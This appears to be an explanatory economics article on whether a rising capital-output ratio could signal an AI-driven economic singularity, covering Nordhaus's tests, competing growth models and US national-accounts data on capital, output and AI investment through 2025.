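# The capital-output ratio as a test for an AI-driven economic singularity

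## What the capital-output ratio measures and why it was proposed as a test

The capital-output ratio is an economy's stock of capital (its buildings, machines, software and other long-lived productive assets) divided by its annual output. Economists have used it since the mid-twentieth century to study how saving and investment turn into growth. In 2015 the Yale economist William Nordhaus suggested that a rapid, accelerating rise in the ratio would be one sign of an approaching economic singularity, meaning a lasting, accelerating rise in growth driven by information technology.

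The word "singularity" came to economics from computer science, where writers had argued that machines would one day surpass human intelligence, design still better machines and leave people with nothing to add to production. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, observed that this discussion contained no explicit economics. He asked whether the national accounts, the official record of a country's output, income and assets, could reveal an approaching singularity. He hoped to keep a "running scoreboard" of whether the economy was stagnating, accelerating or growing steadily, a phrase he kept in a revised draft (Nordhaus, 2017). The introduction to the published article (Nordhaus, 2021), reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), refers to tests that can give "early warning signs".

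Nordhaus dates the singularity from the point when growth passes 20% a year. An economy growing at that rate doubles in less than four years. *Capital is Back* (Piketty and Zucman, 2013) estimates that United States national income grew 2.8% a year between 1970 and 2010, a rate at which it doubles roughly every 25 years.

Progress in computing is a poor guide to the whole economy. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, but nearly everything people buy still takes labour, energy and materials to make. Economic growth is a more direct measure, but it is ambiguous because, as Nordhaus notes, productivity growth could speed up for reasons other than information technology. He therefore looked for further quantities, including the capital-output ratio, that should move in a recognisable way if computers and software were gradually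 taking over production.

### Three ways to count capital

The capital-output ratio divides a stock, the capital that exists at a given date, by a flow, the output produced over a period. If a country owns $60 trillion of capital and produces $20 trillion of goods and services in a year, its ratio is 3, sometimes written as 300%, and it would need three years of its entire output to replace its capital. The ratio rises whenever capital grows faster than output. If capital grows by 5% and output by 3%, the ratio rises from 3 to about 3.06.

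The ratio can be calculated with either gross or net output. Net output is gross output minus depreciation, the value that capital lost during the year by wearing out or going out of date. If depreciation is $3 trillion in the example, the same capital equals 3 years of gross output but about 3.5 years of net output. Nordhaus divides by gross business product, while Piketty and Zucman use net figures, so the levels of their ratios are not directly comparable. The gap between the gross and net ratios widens when businesses shift towards computers, which go out of date faster than buildings do.

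The larger difficulty is how to add up the capital. A lorry, an office block and a payroll program have no common unit, so adding them requires prices, and there is more than one price to choose from. Suppose a company buys a server for $10,000 and a year later replaces it with one that is twice as capable and costs the same. The company's capital hasn't grown if each server is valued at what the company paid, but it has doubled if both are valued at the first year's price per unit of capability.

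The **real capital-output ratio**, which Nordhaus tests, is the quantity of capital divided by the quantity of output, with both corrected for changes in price and quality. A machine twice as capable counts as two machines, which economists call counting in efficiency units. For the United States, researchers calculate the ratio from quantity indexes for fixed assets and output published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the government agency that compiles the national accounts. Nordhaus uses private fixed assets, which include business buildings, equipment, housing, software and research, but not land. Only the growth of the real ratio is meaningful, because the level of an index depends on the base year the statisticians pick.

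The **current-cost capital-output ratio** gives a different answer because it compares money values, with each asset valued at what it would cost to replace today, after depreciation. By this measure, the company had $10,000 of capital when it bought the first server and has $10,000 now. The old server would have dropped to $5,000 at most by now, since that is the current price of an equally capable machine. The BEA also publishes these values, as the current-cost net stock of fixed assets.

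The **wealth-income ratio** is the market value of all wealth, including land and housing, divided by a year's national income. A server enters this measure through the share price of the company that owns it, which depends on the profits investors expect. A stock-market boom or a jump in house prices therefore raises the ratio even if nobody installs new machines. Piketty and Zucman use this measure. They write β for the ratio of private wealth (what households own, minus their debts) to national income, and βₙ when they add the government's net wealth. National wealth in their accounts consists of land, housing, other domestic capital and the country's net claims on foreigners. They assembled the figures from the national balance sheets of eight rich countries, because national accounts had until recently dealt mostly with flows. The Federal Reserve now publishes such balance sheets for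 the United States every quarter, and the World Inequality Database, a research project both economists are associated with, publishes wealth-income ratios for many countries.

Piketty and Zucman also use "capital-output ratio" to mean domestic capital divided by net domestic output. Their domestic capital includes land at market value, so their ratio is different from the one in Nordhaus's test.

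### How prices connect the real and current-cost ratios

The server example already contains the link between the real ratio and the current-cost ratio. Let K be the quantity of capital and Y the quantity of output, and let p_K and p_Y be their prices. Then

K / Y = (p_K K / p_Y Y) ÷ (p_K / p_Y)

The real capital-output ratio equals the current-cost ratio divided by the price of capital relative to the price of output. This identity, which Nordhaus gives in a footnote, holds by definition.

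Suppose the current-cost ratio stays at 3 for decades while capital goods get 2% cheaper each year relative to output. The country's capital stock is always worth three years' output, but the same amount of output buys more capital goods each year.

| Year | Price of capital relative to output | Current-cost ratio | Real ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 3 | 4.5 |
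| 35 | 0.49 | 3 | 6.1 |

The real ratio doubles in about 35 years. An economist who follows only money values would report that nothing had happened.

The real ratio can be no more accurate than the price index used to calculate it. If the relative price of capital truly falls by 2% a year but statisticians measure only half of that fall, the published real ratio will take about 70 years to double. It is hard to judge how much better this year's server is than last year's, and harder still for software. Nordhaus conceded in the 2015 version that this test needs an accurate price of capital relative to output, whereas tests built on money values hardly depend on price indexes. He expected part of the error to cancel, because computers and software are capital goods and also part of output, so underrating their improvement understates both the top and the bottom of the ratio. But output also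 includes services such as haircuts and hospital stays, and the two errors cancel fully only if the underrated goods make up the same share of output as of the capital stock.

Some economists doubt that "the quantity of capital" means anything precise. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group at Cambridge in England argued that the reasoning behind it was circular, because adding up different machines requires prices, those prices depend on the rate of interest, and economists were using the total to explain the rate of interest. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models an economy after AI has automated cognitive work, lists this among the unresolved objections to its own production equations. The objection is more serious for a theory of profits than for a search for a large, accelerating trend, but it is a reason not to read much into small movements in the ratio.

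### Kaldor's constant ratio

A trend in the capital-output ratio can serve as a signal only if the ratio does not normally have one. In 1961, the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed several "stylised facts" about growth in industrial countries, one of which was that the ratio shows no clear trend over long periods. Capital per worker had risen greatly, but output per worker had grown at about the same pace.

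Kaldor added the condition that one has to allow for factories and offices that stand idle in a slump. If output drops by 4% in a recession and the capital stock stays the same, a ratio of 3 rises to 3.125 even though no capital has been added, and the recovery brings it back down. Movements over a year or two are therefore weak evidence of a long-run change. A drift that lasts through several booms and slumps is stronger evidence, because something must be making capital and output grow at different rates for decades.

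Theorists built a constant capital-output ratio into their standard models, in which the ratio settles at a fixed level as the economy grows. A lasting rise or fall in the ratio would suggest that the economy had left that path. In the model Nordhaus uses to describe a singularity, capital in efficiency units outgrows output by a widening margin.

Ordinary events complicate the test because they can also move the ratio for a long time. It rises when a country starts saving more, and also when growth slows, which is the opposite of a singularity. A second complication, which follows from the price identity, is that when capital goods steadily get cheaper relative to output, Kaldor's constancy can hold for the current-cost ratio or the real ratio, but not both. In the table's economy, the current-cost ratio is constant, but the real ratio still doubles every 35 years without any explosion in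 growth.

A rise in the real ratio is therefore weak evidence on its own, so it matters a lot that Nordhaus's test requires an "accelerating rise". If the annual fall in the relative price of capital went from 2% to 4% and then to 8%, while the current-cost ratio stayed fixed, the doubling time of the real ratio would shrink from 35 years to 17 and then to about 8. That pattern would be much harder to attribute to thrift or a sluggish economy.

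### The ratio among Nordhaus's six tests

The other tests rely on two more terms. The **capital share** is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. Nordhaus measures it as all income other than labour compensation. This broad definition includes depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed, some of which are pay for their work.

The **elasticity of substitution** measures how easily capital replaces labour. It is the percentage by which firms raise their capital per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. An airline replaces some labour if it flies with one pilot instead of two, and all of it if it uses a drone. Nordhaus uses this example to explain why a machine that replaces people entirely differs from one that only helps them.

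The elasticity determines how the capital share changes when capital becomes plentiful. In money values, the capital share equals the capital-output ratio times the yearly return on capital. With a ratio of 3 and a return of 10%, owners receive 30% of income. Suppose the ratio doubles to 6 and the return falls because capital is more plentiful. If the return halves to 5%, the share stays at 30% and the elasticity is exactly one. If capital can readily replace workers, the return falls less, say to 6%, so the share rises to 36% and the elasticity is above one. If the return falls to 4%, the share shrinks to 24% and the elasticity is below one.

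Nordhaus's singularity requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, which makes them "gross substitutes". Economists dispute whether real economies meet this condition, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* suggests that the elasticity may not be stable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a growth model in which accumulating data drives automation. The model also produces unbounded output, but it does not assume gross substitutes, which the paper lists as one of two differences from Nordhaus.

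Nordhaus calls his tests "supply-side" because they concern how firms produce things. He examined consumers' spending separately and concluded that it could speed up growth but not make it unbounded. In the 2017 version, he tests whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, whether productivity growth is rising, whether the capital share is rising, whether the real capital-output ratio is rising at an accelerating rate, and whether information capital (computers, communications equipment, software and, in his tables, research and development) is a growing share of all capital. The sixth test is whether productivity is surging in industries outside information technology, which would suggest that statisticians are missing improvements in the equipment those industries buy.

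The capital-output ratio was also on the 2015 version of the list, but that version had no separate tests for the elasticity or for mismeasurement. It instead included tests of whether the fall in capital goods prices was accelerating and whether wage growth was accelerating. The capital-output ratio partly covers the price test that Nordhaus dropped because, by the identity, if capital goods prices fell ever faster while the current-cost ratio held steady, the real ratio would have to rise ever faster.

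## What growth theory predicts for the ratio

In Nordhaus's model, the real capital-output ratio rises and the current-cost ratio falls as an economy approaches a singularity. Economists who agree on the model can therefore still disagree about which way "the" ratio should move.

### A model of runaway growth

The model has one kind of output, which people either consume or turn into new capital:

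Y = F(AK, L)

K is capital measured by its cost, meaning the output people gave up to build it. A is the productivity of each unit of capital, so AK is capital in efficiency units. Nordhaus assumes that all technical progress raises A, at constant rate h. He treats all capital as information capital and puts every other input into L, "labour", which grows slowly at rate n.

People invest a fixed fraction s of output each year, while a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out:

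yearly change in K = sY − δK

Let α be the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. Under perfect competition α equals the capital share. Output growth is then a weighted average:

growth of Y = α × (h + growth of K) + (1 − α) × n

If α is 0.3, a 10% yearly improvement in capital directly adds 3 percentage points to growth. It adds further growth when some of the extra output is invested in new capital. The long-run effect depends on how α changes as effective capital outgrows labour, which depends on the elasticity of substitution between them.

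With an elasticity below one, α shrinks towards zero. Labour becomes the constraint, and income per person eventually stops growing even though machines keep improving. With an elasticity of exactly one, α is constant and growth settles at n + αh/(1 − α), which is 4.3% a year for constant labour, α = 0.3 and h = 10%.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, α rises towards one and output comes to depend on effective capital alone. Output per unit of K then grows at the rate h indefinitely. Since investment is a fixed fraction of output, the capital stock grows by a larger percentage every year, and the growth rate has no upper limit.

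Nordhaus ran a simulation to check that this result wasn't a mistake or millennia away, using constant labour, h = 10% and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years, and it passes 20% a year at about the time the capital share passes 80%. Wages are also growing 200% a year by year 80, because total output grows faster than labour's share of it shrinks.

The choice of 1.25 is debatable. Nordhaus found published estimates both above and below one and concluded that the data could not determine which were right. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), calibrated models of AI-driven growth use an elasticity between tasks of 0.5 to 0.67, based on estimates for capital and labour. In Nordhaus's model, an elasticity that low leads to stagnation.

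### Capital counted by what it can do

The real capital-output ratio corresponds to AK/Y if statisticians fully correct for quality. To see how far it should rise, suppose the elasticity, σ, does not vary with capital per worker. The capital share is then proportional to AK/Y raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives the same formula for its model of automation. At σ = 1.25 the power is one fifth, so AK/Y is proportional to the fifth power of the capital share.

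A capital share that goes from 30% to 80% rises by a factor of 2.67. At an elasticity of 1.25, the real ratio rises by the fifth power of that, so it would rise by a factor of about 135 before growth reached 20%. This result is very sensitive to the elasticity, and the factor would be 19 at 1.5 and almost 50,000 at 1.1. Because the capital share can't exceed 100%, the ratio at 1.25 could only triple again after the share reached 80%.

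In Nordhaus's simulation, the ratio of effective capital to output rises by larger amounts over time but by smaller percentages, so his statement that effective capital will rise "increasingly rapidly" relative to output is true only of the amounts. If the economy starts with a capital share of 30% and a steady current-cost ratio, effective capital grows about 14% a year and output about 4%, so the real ratio rises about 10% a year. By the time output is growing 20% a year with a capital share of 80%, effective capital is growing 25% and the real ratio only about 5%.

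His better argument for acceleration, which the one-capital simulation leaves out, is that information capital should become a larger part of the total. If information capital improves by 10% a year and other capital doesn't improve, the average improvement is 1% a year when information capital makes up a tenth of the stock and 5% when it makes up half. The real ratio would then rise faster and faster until information capital dominated the stock.

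Without acceleration, a rise in the real ratio tells economists little, because the model produces one at any elasticity:

| Elasticity | Capital share | Growth of output | Real ratio, AK/Y | Current-cost ratio, K/Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below one | Falls towards zero | Slows to the growth of labour | Keeps rising, eventually at rate h | Rises as growth slows, then settles |
| One | Constant | Settles at a steady rate | Keeps rising at rate h | Constant |
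| Above one | Rises towards 100% | Rises without limit | Rises, then levels off | Falls towards zero |

Jones and Tonetti model production as many tasks, all of them essential, each of which either people or machines can do. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, which makes the power in the share formula negative. A rise in the capital share from 30% to 80% then goes with a fall of about a third in effective capital per unit of output. The share can rise because machines take over more tasks, which spreads the existing capital more thinly. They estimate that the overall productivity of capital in American private business fell by 1% a year from 1950 to 2023, even though machines got better at the tasks they did. Effective capital depends on how many tasks machines perform, which a price index can't measure, so it may move differently from the government's quality-corrected stock.

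### Capital counted by what it costs

The current-cost ratio corresponds to K/Y in the model. Dividing the equation for the change in capital by K shows that capital grows at the rate g = sY/K − δ. Rearranged, this becomes

K/Y = s / (g + δ)

where g is the growth of capital. When saving is 20% of output and depreciation is 5% a year, the ratio is 2.9 if capital grows 2% a year and 0.8 if it grows 20%. Capital that grows quickly is mostly new, and the economy hasn't had time to pile up many years' worth of output. Higher saving only partly makes up for this. If people tripled their saving to 60% of output, the ratio at 20% growth would still be only 2.4.

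The two ratios can therefore move in opposite directions in the same year. When output growth reaches 20% a year in Nordhaus's simulation, effective capital is growing 25% a year. Better machines account for 10 points of that growth, so capital at cost is growing only 15%. The real ratio is rising by about 5% a year while the current-cost ratio is falling by about 5%.

The capital-output ratio could fall more in practice than in the model, which assumes that progress improves old and new machines alike. If progress improves only new machines, old ones lose value faster, which has the same effect as a higher depreciation rate δ.

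In Nordhaus's growth equation, output per unit of capital rises without limit, and the return on capital rises with it. But in the 2017 version of the paper, he also writes that the return falls to zero as growth accelerates, which is inconsistent with that equation. The capital share equals the current-cost ratio times the return, so a share near 100% and a return near zero would require an enormous ratio.

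### Saving and the wealth-income ratio

Piketty and Zucman use a net version of the formula:

β = s / g

Here s is net saving (saving minus the replacement of worn-out capital) as a share of national income, and g is the growth rate of that income. The formula has no depreciation term because saving and income are both measured after subtracting depreciation. With net saving of 10%, they put the long-run ratio at about 300% when growth is 3% and about 600% when it is 1.5%. At 20% growth it would be 50%. The formula gives the long-run ratio if asset prices keep pace with other prices, so a stock-market boom can push the actual ratio far above that level for years.

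In *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, Krusell and Smith (2014) object to the assumption that net saving stays constant when growth slows. The larger capital is relative to income, the more output goes to replacing what wears out, and the more people must save in total to keep net saving at 10%. With 5% depreciation, gross saving would have to be about 23% of output at 3% growth and 33% at 1.5%, and it would approach 100% as growth fell to zero. Krusell and Smith argue that people don't behave like this. They found that American net saving dropped close to zero as growth slowed after the war, which fits standard theories of saving, where net saving falls to zero along with growth.

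The textbook growth model holds gross saving constant instead. With gross saving of 26% and depreciation of 5%, halving growth from 3% to 1.5% raises the ratio of capital to net output from 3.9 to 5, an increase of under 30%. Under Piketty and Zucman's formula, the ratio would double. Krusell and Smith think that American data best fit a different theory, in which people choose their saving optimally. In that theory, gross and net saving both fall as growth slows, and the ratio again rises only modestly.

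Part of the dispute was about the depreciation rate. Equitable Growth's *Department of "Huh?!"* criticised Krusell and Smith for using 10% in an earlier version of the argument, when 3% or 5% was more realistic. Econbrowser's *Educating Brad DeLong* (2014) replied that the main objection, which is to assuming a constant net saving rate, holds at any positive depreciation rate, because constant net saving would eventually require all of GDP to go into capital formation. The objection therefore stands, but its practical importance depends on the depreciation rate. When growth halves from 3% to 1.5%, the ratio of capital to gross output rises 13% if depreciation is 10%, and 33% if it is 3%.

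For an economic singularity, which involves faster growth, the disagreement matters much less:

| Growth | Gross ratio, gross saving 20% | Net ratio, gross saving 20% | β, net saving 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| 3% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The first two columns of ratios assume 5% depreciation. All three fall as growth rises, and they differ most when growth is slow.

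### A boom before the fall

These figures apply once capital and output have had time to adjust to each other. During a transition, companies might build data centres, chip factories and power stations years before the new capital raises output much.

Suppose an economy with a current-cost ratio of 2.9 raises investment from 20% to 30% of output while output keeps growing at 2%. After ten years the ratio would be about 3.6. If the investment then raised output growth to 20%, the ratio would fall toward 1.2, dropping below its original 2.9 in about a year and a half. A jump that sudden is unrealistic, but a slower increase in growth would also make the ratio rise and then fall. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) leaves the ratio out of its indicators because of this ambiguity.

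The rise would be hard to interpret while it was happening, because companies also raise the ratio when they buy machines nobody needs. For the first few years the figures would look the same in both cases. Only a later acceleration in output would show that the boom had been the start of a singularity.

### Would the ratio move in time?

In Nordhaus's simulation there is plenty of warning, most of it from output itself. With constant labour, output growth is at least the capital share times h as long as capital isn't shrinking. When the share reaches 50%, growth is therefore above 5% a year, which anyone following GDP would notice, and the economy is still roughly thirty years from the 20% threshold.

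That long approach depends on smooth progress and on machines replacing labour gradually. A commenter in a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper argues that if AI begins to improve itself only after crossing some threshold, the effect is "almost by definition invisible in present data".

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presented a model of this kind in 2001. In it, ordinary computers assist people, while machines that could replace them are at first too expensive to use. Computer prices halve every two years, and the world economy initially grows at a familiar 4.3% a year. Once the replacement machines become cheap enough to compete with wages, investors start building them and growth settles at 45% a year. Before then, there are none for statisticians to count. If people kept 5% of output as pay for jobs that only humans could do, the economy would still double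 every 27 months.

Economists would get some warning in a more gradual version, in which Hanson lets jobs differ in how large an advantage people have over computers. With plausible numbers, computers go from doing a quarter of all types of job to doing three quarters in four years. The United States publishes its detailed fixed-asset accounts once a year, so economists would get about four readings, and they could easily mistake the first for noise. Hanson assumes that new machines are available instantly, but real factories take time to build. That delay would slow the transition and might make it visible in investment figures beforehand.

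Bottlenecks could hide the change for much longer. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that still need people "weak links", because the scarcest task limits total output. They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at tasks accounting for a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth can't accelerate much until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

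Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures in which automation continues at its historical pace. In one, machines eventually do every task. In another, they never do 3% of tasks, and in the last they approach full automation without reaching it. Growth eventually becomes explosive in the fully automated economy and falls to a low rate in the economy where some tasks always need people, but the paths are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years". Growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. With their figures for investment, depreciation and population growth, the current-cost ratio would fall from 2.5 to about 2.35 over half a century, which is far too small a change to serve as a warning.

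They also consider a faster case in which machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and the current-cost ratio would halve by about 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), which cites 13% growth by 2040 from a different version of the paper, argues that even this is too slow. It predicts at least 30% by then, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. In either case, rapid output growth would be obvious by the time the ratio had fallen far.

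Nordhaus would answer the threshold argument by asking how much of the economy the new technology accounts for. Growth in computing power has to be weighted by what people pay for it, and information technology can take over the economy only if its share of spending rises. That share rises only if the quantity people buy grows faster than the price falls. Experience supports him so far. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to computers and related equipment peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3%.

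This is a good reply to anyone who extrapolates from chip speeds, but it doesn't rule out a threshold. The small share shows that computers contribute little to output now, but it doesn't show how fast the share could rise once machines replaced workers instead of assisting them. In *Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias post responding to the first version of the paper, Hanson praises Nordhaus's model as a standard for others to meet but says it is far from the only possible one. Nordhaus expects the displacement of labour to "flash warning signals" in time for people to prepare. They would have decades in his simulation, compared with about four years in Hanson's gradual version.

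## What United States national accounts show

The real capital-output ratio has fallen in American data since 1960. Nordhaus divided private fixed assets, corrected for quality, by gross business product, the output of the business sector. He measured how fast this ratio grew in three periods, both overall and for separate types of capital.

| Yearly growth relative to business output | 1960–1990 | 1990–2000 | 2000–2012 |
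|---|---|---|---|
| All private fixed assets | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| Information processing equipment | 6.4% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Research and development | 2.5% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Software | 18.2% | 10.2% | 3.2% |

The overall ratio fell by about a quarter in 52 years, and Nordhaus scored the test as negative. The change from −1.2% to −0.2% a year came as growth in both output and capital slowed, so it does not appear to be the start of an acceleration. Private business output grew 4% a year in the 1990s and 2.8% from 2000 to 2007, according to *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), a release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

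Nordhaus's 2021 article almost certainly uses the same figures. The capital stock workbook in its data archive, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), dates from June 2014, although one of the productivity files dates from 2019.

Two of the other five tests were weakly positive. The capital share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, a pace that would take it to 80% around 2100. Information capital had also grown as a share of the capital stock, from 3.3% in 1960 to 8.9% in 2012, but most of that increase came before 1990. Nordhaus scored the tests of productivity growth and mismeasurement as negative and the test of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as ambiguous.

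His table of growth rates probably contains an error. The rows for all intellectual property and nonresidential intellectual property should match, because both have the same share of the capital stock in his other table, but the first is 2.3 percentage points higher in every period. The lower figure for 2000–2012, 1.8% a year, fits the growth of software and research. The higher figure, 4.1%, could be right only if films, music and other artistic works had outgrown output by about 13% a year.

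Housing may be a bigger problem. The BEA counts owner-occupied homes as fixed assets (*Fixed Assets by Type*), but the usual measure of business output leaves out the yearly value of living in them. Nordhaus's ratio therefore probably includes these homes in capital but not in output. If the housing stock grew more slowly than business output, it pulled the ratio down for reasons that have little to do with computers.

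### Why information capital did not lift the total

Information capital was growing much faster than output, but there was too little of it to matter. In 2012 information processing equipment made up 3.7% of private fixed assets, software 1.6% and research and development 3.6%. Multiplying each share by its growth rate for 2000–2012 gives the contribution to the overall ratio:

(3.7% × 3.9) + (1.6% × 3.2) + (3.6% × 1.4) ≈ 0.25 percentage points a year

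The overall ratio fell by 0.2% a year, so capital other than information capital must have subtracted about 0.45 percentage points a year. This other capital, mostly buildings, made up 91% of the stock and shrank by about 0.5% a year relative to output. At those growth rates, information capital would have needed to be about 15% of the stock, rather than 9%, to stop the overall ratio from falling.

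The contribution wasn't growing either. With 1990 shares, the same calculation for the 1990s gives about a third of a point a year.

Falling prices explain why such fast growth had so little effect. The quantity of computers rose 21% a year relative to output in the 1990s and 6% a year from 2000 to 2012, yet their share of the value of the capital stock fell from 0.7% in 1990 to 0.5% in 2012. An overall quantity index weights each asset by its value, so computers gain no weight when their prices fall as fast as their quality improves.

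Nordhaus estimated how strongly businesses respond when one type of capital becomes cheaper relative to the rest. If this elasticity is above one, they buy so much more that its share of the capital stock rises. For 2000–2015, he estimated elasticities of 1.25 for software and 1.93 for research, but only 0.6 for computers. The acceleration he was looking for depends on information capital becoming a larger share of the total, but computers' share was falling.

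### From 2012 to 2025

The real capital stock grows each year by roughly net investment (new capital minus depreciation) divided by the stock's value at the start of the year. Private fixed assets were worth $70.3 trillion at the end of 2024, according to BEA's *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets* (2025). Net private investment averaged $1.24 trillion over the four quarters of 2025, based on the figures in BEA's *Net domestic investment* (2026). The stock therefore grew about 1.8%. Private business output grew 2.6%, so the real capital-output ratio fell by about 0.8%.

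BEA's annual figures for earlier years give a similar result. From 2019 to 2025 the stock grew by about 1.8% a year on average and output by 2.7%, so the ratio fell by about 0.9% a year. These investment figures include inventories, which aren't fixed assets. BEA's *Net private domestic investment* (2024) gives fixed investment separately up to 2023, and using it changes the average by less than 0.1 percentage points.

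The BLS instead estimates capital services, the yearly flow of work that capital does, by weighting each asset by what it would cost to rent for a year. If investors want a 5% return, a $1,000 server that loses 30% of its value each year has to earn $350 a year, while $1,000 of office building that loses 2% has to earn $70. A dollar of servers therefore counts five times as much as a dollar of offices. The BLS also leaves out owner-occupied homes, which removes the housing mismatch, and adds land and inventories.

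| Period | Yearly growth of stock relative to output | Yearly growth of services relative to output |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | −1.2% | +0.5% |
| 2000–2012 | −0.2% | +0.6% (2000–2007) |
| 2007–2019 | – | +0.2% |
| 2019–2025 | about −0.9% | −0.1% |
| 2025 | about −0.8% | +0.2% |

In the 1990s and 2000s, capital services grew faster than output because businesses were shifting towards short-lived equipment and software, while the capital stock, much of it buildings, grew more slowly than output. The ratios of both to output have fallen since 2019, though the services ratio has fallen only slightly. Neither ratio has accelerated upwards, and the rise in services relative to output faded when an approaching singularity should have strengthened it.

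Figures for single years are unreliable. Output per unit of capital services rose 5.3% in 2021, according to BLS's *Private Business Sector* (2026), as businesses resumed using capital that had stood idle during the pandemic. The 2025 figure is also preliminary, because the BLS bases it on six broad types of capital instead of the usual 90.

The detailed figures, which end in 2024, show a change within information capital. Software grew 10.6% a year from 2019 to 2024 and research 5.8%, both faster than in 2007–2019. Computers grew only 6.1% a year, compared with 28.6% in the 1990s, and their growth slowed to 5% in 2024. Software and research are now the main source of growth in capital services, and equipment contributes about a third as much as intellectual property.

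### AI spending beside the whole capital stock

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $381 billion on capital in 2025, up from $226 billion in 2024, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The paper's estimate for 2026 is about $755 billion, based mostly on the companies' own forecasts. These amounts equal about 0.5% of the $70 trillion private capital stock for 2025 and 1.1% for 2026.

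These figures overstate the effect on the American ratio. They cover spending worldwide, include warehouses and offices, and don't subtract depreciation, which is heavy for servers. The same companies were already spending $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. The increase over that level is about $600 billion in 2026, or 0.85% of the capital stock. If all of the increase were spent in the United States and nothing else changed, it would roughly cancel the real ratio's recent fall of 0.8–0.9% a year.

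So far, other investment has fallen. Net private investment was about the same in 2025 as in 2024, even though the five companies spent $155 billion more. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that corporate equipment investment would have shrunk without AI. In the first quarter of 2026, net private investment was still only $1.25 trillion at an annual rate.

The current-cost ratio has not changed much either. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) value all fixed assets, including the government's, at $91.5 trillion at the end of 2024 and $94.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. Divided by Wachter and Wachter's GDP figures, each total is about 3.1 years of output.

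They use this spending to infer how much more productive the companies expect AI to become, reasoning that the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. In their model, the capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. They estimate that the five companies will spend $1.09 trillion in 2027, which would be justified only if productivity in the AI sector rose by a factor of about 2.7. That rise would add between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, depending on whether further jumps in productivity follow.

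In the model, an unexpected jump in productivity raises output at once, so the AI sector's capital-output ratio falls. Companies then invest until the ratio returns to its old level. If they expect more jumps, they invest beforehand, and the ratio rises above that level. An investment boom could therefore mean that companies are catching up with past productivity gains or preparing for gains they expect, and the ratio alone doesn't show which.

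The estimate depends on the companies' judgement being sound. Wachter and Wachter note that telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, and that AI spending would reach 2.4% in 2026. Their method would also have implied a productivity boom if applied to the telecommunications figures.

### How much the price indexes matter

A large enough error in the price indexes for chips and software could reverse the sign of Nordhaus's result. Information capital was 8.9% of the capital stock in 2012, so an extra 2.25% a year of unmeasured improvement would have added 0.2 points to the growth of real capital, enough to cancel the fall of 2000–2012. The error would have to be somewhat larger because the same goods are also part of output, but an error of that size is plausible in such an index. To cancel the fall since 2019, statisticians would have to be missing improvement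 of about 10% a year, assuming information capital still had its 2012 share.

Errors can also make the published capital-output ratio fall more slowly than the true one. This happens if statisticians underrate the phones and internet services that households buy, which makes measured output too low. Nordhaus considered an extreme case in which they miss 10% a year of the improvement in these products, which make up 2.5% of GDP. He put the effect on growth at 0.025% a year and dismissed it, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, a quarter of the 1% annual productivity growth he found for 2000 to 2014.

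For AI, the indexes determine how much real capital a given amount of spending counts as. If this year's chips do 40% more work per dollar than last year's but the index captures only a quarter of that improvement, the same spending counts as 10% more real investment instead of 40%. Econbrowser's *Prospects for Computer Equipment Investment* (2025) therefore plots computer investment relative to GDP in both nominal and real terms. The nominal ratio rose by 0.3 percentage points between mid-2023 and mid-2025.

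BEA is still revising its methods. BEA (2026) announced in August that it would replace a consumer price index for software with a composite that also covers game publishing and hosting services. In its research on data as an asset (2026), BEA also experiments with counting as capital the data that companies produce for their own use, which makes measured growth faster. The September 2026 update of the accounts may slightly change the estimates above for 2019–2025, which predate it. The update covers every quarter from the start of 2021, according to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026).

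### Two later studies that treat the ratio differently

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows 12 indicators in its Transformation Tracker. It keeps Nordhaus's tests for productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It drops the capital-output ratio, which is ambiguous, and the tests for the elasticity of substitution and for mismeasurement, which are hard to keep up to date. It adds other indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation.

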